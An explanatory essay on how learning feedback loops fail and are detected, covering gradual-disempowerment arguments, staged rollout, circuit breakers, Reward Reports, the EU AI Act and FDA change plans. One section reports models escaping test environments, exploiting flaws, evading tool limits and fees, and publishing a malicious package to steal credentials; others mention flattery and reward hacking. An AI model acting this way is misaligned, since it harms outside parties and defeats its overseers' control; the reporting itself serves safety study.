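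Real markets have buyers who step in when prices are low, and exchanges that pause trading, as happened in the flash crash. In a late 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI made fully autonomous decisions, though that figure is now two years old. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use and the industry's dependence on a few suppliers. If so, they might not notice a program's share of a market growing from 40% to 70%.

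In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run power plants, water systems and factories. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety and to prepare for AI failures. Like the financial reports, it warns of possible failures but doesn't document a case where a learning loop caused a disaster.

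### Slow failure across a society

Some researchers think the worst failure might happen without a sudden crisis. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to improve what people can measure than what they want. For instance, police could reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers.

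At first people would notice these problems and correct the proxies. Christiano expected this to get harder as the systems became more complex, until the corrections themselves relied on trial and error against some other measure. Powerful organizations that benefited from the existing measures would also resist changing them. By the time people agreed that something was wrong, they might no longer be able to fix it. This would be over-optimization across a whole society, and as in the three-answer example, real improvement would come first.

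The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists have long studied employers who hire agents who know more than they do. This research has found that such agents take some advantage of their employers, but it has not found that the losses become disastrous as the agents get smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that the research rarely covers agents far more capable than their employers, so it neither supports nor refutes Christiano's prediction.

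Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a future in which companies gradually automate everything from mining to management and trade mostly with one another. Any company that slows down to check whether its work still benefits people loses business to one that doesn't. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because it continues no matter which company plays which part. Eventually the automated economy uses up resources that people need to survive.

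Suppose automated companies start with 10% of the market and grow by 10% a year, while companies that keep human review grow by 5%. The automated share reaches 22% after 20 years and 53% after 50, even if no manager changes policy. A law requiring all companies to keep human review would remove the advantage, so the argument depends on whether governments could agree on such a law and enforce it across borders.

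Christiano disagreed with Critch about the cause. He thought AI systems that served their owners well would warn them where the economy was heading and help them coordinate, so Critch's scenario also requires systems that fail to serve their owners. But a warning isn't enough if each owner still loses money by acting on it alone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that institutions stay responsive to people because they depend on them. Governments need citizens' taxes and labor, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to pass them on. The paper argues that this dependence would weaken if AI could do people's work more cheaply. It compares this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers. Losses of influence in one area could then reinforce losses in another, as when companies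 that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

The oil comparison also shows the argument's weak point. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so citizens can keep control of a state that doesn't depend heavily on their labor. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. People might also keep their influence through voting, ownership and AI advisers that serve them well, and Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that all of these fail together.

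These arguments suggest how each of the four conditions could be met. Competition supplies the push, and profit and approval ratings leave out much of the harm. The whole economy is affected, and the institutions that would have to reverse the damage depend on the systems that cause it. Small cases, such as proxies that go wrong and rival sellers that learn to charge more, support some of the steps. There is no comparable evidence that the steps combine into a permanent loss of control. None of the arguments requires reinforcement learning, since companies can produce the same effect by repeatedly keeping whatever raises a metric.

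### Models that reached live systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under development had reached real computer systems outside their test environments. In November, OpenAI described its measures against this in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone can't contain highly capable models. Later, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected the access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

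OpenAI now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. That would be quick enough for many failures, but the third X-15 rocket plane broke up in half that time after its controller began to oscillate.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

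It considered these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions described it as a simulation with no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

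These incidents show models coming into contact with the outside world, but they don't show a runaway learning loop. In a runaway loop, training would reward a model for getting around a restriction, the next version would do it more often, and that version's successes would be used to train the one after it. The four earlier cases happened in evaluations, which measure a model and don't normally train it. Anthropic found that each case involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and found no sign that the model had other goals.

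Anthropic also checked whether biased reasoning, its term for interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, became more common during training. Some models had this habit, and it appeared in records of reinforcement learning. Its rate didn't increase as training went on, and it has generally become less common in newer models. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause. These results are evidence against compounding, but they cover only one habit at one company.

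The incidents are relevant to how widely a failure could spread and whether people could stop the system in time. A model with internet access can affect people who never chose to use it. Each run in the four earlier cases involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### The record so far

Sceptics can point out that people noticed and reversed most of the known failures. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, Cursor repaired its rewards, and Meta replaced version 12. Most prices recovered on the afternoon of the flash crash. Even the third X-15 had flown dozens of times with its adaptive controller before it crashed. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call that crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

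Many feedback loops weaken when they saturate or take in outside data, and people who get useless answers stop using the product. A loop would have to keep growing despite these limits for long enough to cause a catastrophe, and researchers haven't documented such a loop.

Anthropic's investigation gives the sceptics some further support, because an extensive search for one kind of hidden failure found few cases. After finding the fourth, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe.

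### Failures that nobody reports

The failures people know about may differ from the ones they don't. Suppose that 90 of 100 failures are fast and obvious, and people notice 81 of them. The other ten are slow, and people notice only one. Slow failures would then make up 10% of all failures but only about 1% of the public record.

The claim that people reversed most of the failures they noticed is also partly circular, because people can't deliberately reverse a failure they haven't noticed. And companies choose much of what they publish. Cursor's account of its reward hacking is unusually open, and a competitor with the same problem could have fixed it without disclosing it, or never found it.

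No learning loop is known to have shut down a power grid or killed thousands of people. Such an event would have been hard to hide, even if its cause took time to establish, so the lack of known cases is real evidence that sudden disasters are unlikely, at least with the systems deployed so far. It is much weaker evidence against gradual changes in what people believe or who controls an institution, because these can look like ordinary social change.

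Even a failure with a complete written record can go unnoticed for months. The fourth of Anthropic's serious cases happened in January 2026, but the company's first scan missed it. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

Auditors could get a fairer sample by choosing deployed systems at random and checking them for slow failures, instead of waiting for companies to report them. If slow failures affected 1% of systems and auditors could recognize every one, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 300 audits. Finding none would then be reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%.

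## How failures are detected and limited

Auditors usually start work after a policy is in use. The company that runs the learning loop can act earlier, while measuring what its current policy does, training the next one and releasing it.

### Estimating a policy before anyone uses it

With the news app's coin flips and logged probabilities, engineers can use an old policy's log to estimate how a new policy would perform. This is called *off-policy estimation*. Dividing each reward by the logged probability of the action that earned it is called *inverse-propensity weighting*.

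Suppose the app now shows sports 95% of the time and politics 5%, at all hours. An engineer wonders whether politics in the morning and sports in the evening would get more clicks. The log holds 2,000 visits:

| | Showings | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, politics | 50 | 8 |
| Morning, sports | 950 | 114 |
| Evening, politics | 50 | 4 |
| Evening, sports | 950 | 190 |

Only the first and last rows match what the proposed policy would have done, so the estimate is

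(8 ÷ 0.05 + 190 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 2,000 = (160 + 200) ÷ 2,000 = 0.18

The current policy earned 316 clicks in 2,000 visits, or 0.158 per visit, so the proposed policy looks better at an estimated 0.18. But 160 of the 360 weighted clicks in that estimate come from just eight readers, whose clicks each count twenty times. If two of them hadn't clicked, the estimate would be 0.16 and the advantage would almost disappear. The estimate's margin of error is about plus or minus 0.06.

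Showing the less favored story on 20% of visits would cut that margin nearly in half. The app would also lose about 1.8 clicks per hundred evening visits, since readers prefer sports at that time. Microsoft accepted this kind of loss on MSN's homepage, so the safeguard has worked in a large live product.

This method works much less well for sequences. The partisan strategy described earlier needed ten partisan stories in a row to change a reader. If the current policy shows such a story on 5% of visits, only about one in ten trillion runs of ten visits will consist entirely of partisan stories. A company therefore has to try a long sequence on some users to find out how it affects them.

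### Groups kept off the new policy

A *long-term comparison group* is a random set of users who stay on an old policy for months while everyone else moves to the new one. It can reveal changes that are too slow for an ordinary A/B test. Suppose a new policy raises each reader's clicks by 5% but drives away an extra 1% of readers every month:

| Time since launch | Total clicks, compared with the old policy |
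|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +4.5% |
| 3 months | +1.9% |
| 6 months | −1.1% |
| 12 months | −6.9% |

A two-week test would recommend this policy.

Google found that its search ads changed how users responded to later ads. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described experiments in which Google showed groups of users different ads for a time, then showed every group the same ads and compared how often each group clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from a change in the users. People who had seen poor ads clicked less on later ones, and Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. The news app's publisher could use the same method to learn whether a month of sports stories had changed what its readers like.

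These groups are also useful for detecting changes that build up over many updates. In the earlier example, a harmful habit grew by 5% per update, and telling one version from the next took about 312,000 conversations with each. After 14 updates, the habit has doubled from 1% of conversations to 2%, and the same formula gives only about 1,100 conversations with each version to tell the latest from the original. This comparison still depends on someone recognizing the habit and counting it.

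The control group has to be set up before its members are exposed to the new policy. X users who went back to a chronological feed kept the opinions they had formed while using the algorithmic one, so people who have already used an algorithm can't show what they would have been like without it. The two groups' logs also need to be kept separate in training, or each policy will learn from the other's users.

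People in the comparison group, like those in the hold-out sets described earlier, miss every improvement. A hospital could hardly accept that for a year. A company also has to decide in advance which fixes, such as security patches, everyone will get.

### When both groups share a market

An A/B test assumes that the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other, but in a market it often does. Suppose 200 people request a ride in an hour when only 100 drivers are free. Half of the riders use a new version of the app that reaches drivers faster, and they get 60 of the rides, leaving 40 for the rest. The test shows a 50% improvement, but a full launch wouldn't increase the total number of rides because there would still be only 100 drivers.

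David Holtz and other researchers tested a fee increase on Airbnb by randomizing individual listings and, separately, groups of similar listings. They attributed at least 19.8% of the effect measured in the individual-listing test to interference between listings.

Interference can also hide an effect. If a new ranking promotes angry posts, writers may post more of them, and readers in both the test and control groups will see them. The two groups' feeds then look alike even though both contain more angry posts than before.

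Randomizing whole cities, or switching a whole city between versions every few hours, reduces the problem. But 20 cities are a much smaller sample than two million riders, and chance differences between cities can hide a modest effect. Frequent switching also has the same weakness as the short test, because slow changes carry over from one period to the next.

### Limits in training

Developers commonly use a penalty to keep a chatbot close to a reference model, but its effect depends heavily on which reference they choose. In the sycophancy example, repeated training kept making the chatbot more agreeable only when the company changed the reference each time. However, a fixed reference also limits useful changes, such as those a coding assistant needs to learn about new software.

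Several reward measures are harder to exploit than one if their errors differ. If two reward models each overrate 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both will overrate only 1% of bad answers. If engineers trained them on the same ratings, the figure could be close to 10%. Meta's character chatbot team now treats disagreement between its two reward models as a warning.

How the measures are combined also affects which answer scores higher. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the scores are added, the flattering answer gets 1.5 and the accurate one 1.4. A rule that rejects anything below 0.8 for accuracy would exclude the flattering answer. OpenAI used several signals and still produced a flattering version of GPT-4o.

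A company can also cap how many ratings from one person enter each update. With a cap of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 100 poisoned examples that misled the model in the MIT study. The cap hinders attackers only if accounts are hard to get, and it also discards honest feedback from the most active users. Researchers have studied other defenses against poisoning more through proofs and simulations than through live tests.

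Shortening a news recommender's planning horizon removes its reward for slowly turning readers into partisans, but also its reward for keeping their trust. Managers can bring these long-term incentives back if they choose among versions of the system by monthly clicks.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new policy to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If a service handles a million conversations a day and the new policy does something harmful in one out of 10,000, the first stage should produce about one case a day. The chance of a week with no cases is under 0.1%.

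Each stage of a gradual rollout has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. OpenAI had finished rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update before it recognized the problem.

A small first stage can hide the effects of a feedback loop, because a new policy that handles 1% of traffic produces only 1% of the next training data. In the trading example, an initial price fall of 1% grows to just 1.015% when the program controls 1% of the market, but the same program sends prices into free fall when it controls 70%.

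To be able to roll back a bad update, the company has to keep the old version ready to run and label the data that the bad version collected, so that it can leave that data out of later training. Slower updates leave more time to find a fault before the next version builds on it, but they also delay repairs.

### Automatic halts

Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic halts, which they call *circuit breakers*. The five-second pause in trading during the 2010 flash crash seems to have helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

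US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The index fell far enough to trigger the first halt on four days in March 2020. The halts gave traders time to think but did not remove their reasons to sell. The index never reached the second threshold, but it still closed 12% lower on March 16.

Trading halts worked less well in China. In January 2016 its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing when it fell 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the system. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, traders who feared being locked in had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

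The effect of a halt depends on how people respond to it, and a rule they can anticipate may provoke the behavior it is supposed to stop. Most chatbot users have no reason to rush to act before a halt, but sellers and advertisers might.

Operators can halt a learning system's updates, its actions, or both. Freezing only the updates leaves the current policy running, while halting the actions requires something else to take over. A news app can fall back on having its editors order the stories, but a hospital that has reorganized its staff around a model may have no fallback.

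### A release gate for medical models

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates some of these decisions for medical models. The software compares each retrained model with a minimum standard and a fixed reference, and runs a separate alarm for the model already in use.

One test used hospital records and a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original model caught 72.3% of cases. One retrained version caught 70.2%, which was above the 66% minimum but below the original by more than the 1.5 percentage points allowed, so the software sent it for clinical review. However, the next version caught only 69.7% and passed every check.

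With batches of 500 or more patients, the software also detected every switch to a different hospital, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. But it checks only for changes in patients' recorded features. If doctors withdrew treatment because of a model's forecast, similar patients would have different outcomes, and the software would miss the change. The researchers ran all of these tests on stored data and engineered several of the failures in advance.

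### Tests on real users and on simulated ones

| Safeguard | Strongest test so far |
|---|---|
| Random exploration with logged probabilities | Live, on MSN's homepage |
| Long-term effects measured in randomized groups | Live, on Google's search ads |
| Randomizing groups that share a market | Live, on Airbnb |
| Warning thresholds for reward models | Live at Meta, set after a single failed release |
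| Rollback | Live, with GPT-4o |
| Automatic halts | Live in financial markets, with mixed results |
| Penalties for shifting users' preferences | Simulated users |
| Rotating learners to remove hidden incentives | Simulated learners |
| Correcting police records for patrols | Simulated patrols |
| Automatic release decisions for medical models | Stored hospital data |

Most of the safeguards tested in live systems protect something the company already wants, such as clicks, revenue or a working product. Safeguards designed to protect people's preferences have been tested mainly on simulated people. A likely reason is that they can reduce engagement, as the penalty for shifting preferences did in simulation.

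### Reward Reports

People outside the team can't check how a system's failures are detected and limited without knowing what the system optimizes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a public document that a company would revise throughout a system's life. Its six sections cover basic details, the optimization goal, the people and institutions affected, the technical implementation, the evaluations and the maintenance plans.

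Some of the entries match failures that companies later had. Designers must state whether they filter or discard any data, because filtering or discarding data can teach a model bad behavior, as when Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls. They must also list the metrics that they monitor but leave out of the reward. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to include in such a list.

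The maintenance section sets a schedule for revisions and names events that would require an earlier one, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold. It ends with a log of what changed and why. This log is the main difference from a *model card*, the more common form of documentation, which describes a model at one point in time.

Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a 2022 Meta chatbot meant to improve through user feedback, and then wrote an example for it. The exercise raised basic questions, including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. Their other examples cover a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project.

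No company is publicly known to keep a Reward Report up to date for a live product. The closest equivalents are one-off accounts, such as Cursor's and OpenAI's, published after something had gone wrong. In a 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues recommended making the reports part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties could audit design choices and people could contest them in court. Without such a requirement, a company has little reason to publish its reward, since doing so invites people to game it. Nobody has compared systems with and without these reports, so their effect on failures is unknown.

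### The EU's duty on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, directly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

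The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the applicable date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

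The duty applies only to high-risk systems under the Act, which do not include news apps, coding assistants or most chatbots. Its wording also refers to biased outputs, which fits a feedback loop in policing or lending better than a model that learns to say goodbye because users react to goodbyes with hearts.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that Article 15(4) covers only systems that learn continuously, although a model that no longer learns can also change the people it acts on. They argue that Article 15(1) may fill this gap, because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. But the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". One measure they discuss is how much accuracy varies over time, but a hospital model with self-fulfilling forecasts could do very well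 on that measure.

It's also unclear whether a bank that retrains its credit model every month has a system that "continues to learn". Most deployed reinforcement learning systems are retrained periodically, so the same question applies to most of them.

Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail, and a developer who follows an officially adopted standard can presume compliance. The regulation lists late standards as one reason for the delay. Comments on the draft standard for accuracy and robustness closed in January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a 2026 quality management standard as published and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as still under development.

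### Planned changes to medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer makes it. Since December 2022, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code has let manufacturers skip that review for any change that follows a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA approves along with the device.

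According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a change control plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public briefing on these recommendations, gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The software's plan allows retraining for speed as long as accuracy stays above set levels. A retrained version that runs 20% faster can be released without a new review, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs one. Plans are optional. For automatic updates, the agency suggests firm limits on how much the software may change.

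Companies have used these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on patients whose data was not used to train it, and perform no worse than the old version in subgroups. Fibresolve is a locked model, though, so this was a single supervised update, not a loop that ran by itself. Afdideh and colleagues write that AI devices on the market are generally locked.

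The statute also prevents a series of slightly worse versions from gradually lowering the standard for new devices. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. A manufacturer may compare its new device only with the version of the earlier device that the FDA originally reviewed, not with later versions changed under a plan.

The rules leave much of the monitoring to manufacturers. Afdideh and colleagues note that the rules don't specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or how much decline is acceptable. The FDA's adverse event database doesn't help much, because a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. A plan also covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw, but the harm from a feedback loop usually comes from a response nobody planned for.

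European medical device law has no equivalent plan, although the AI Act allows changes that a developer specified in the original assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications for AI-enabled medical devices in the EU* explains that a pending reform would introduce one. For now, updating a medical model in Europe can require a full reassessment, and many manufacturers avoid the expense by selling a model that doesn't change.
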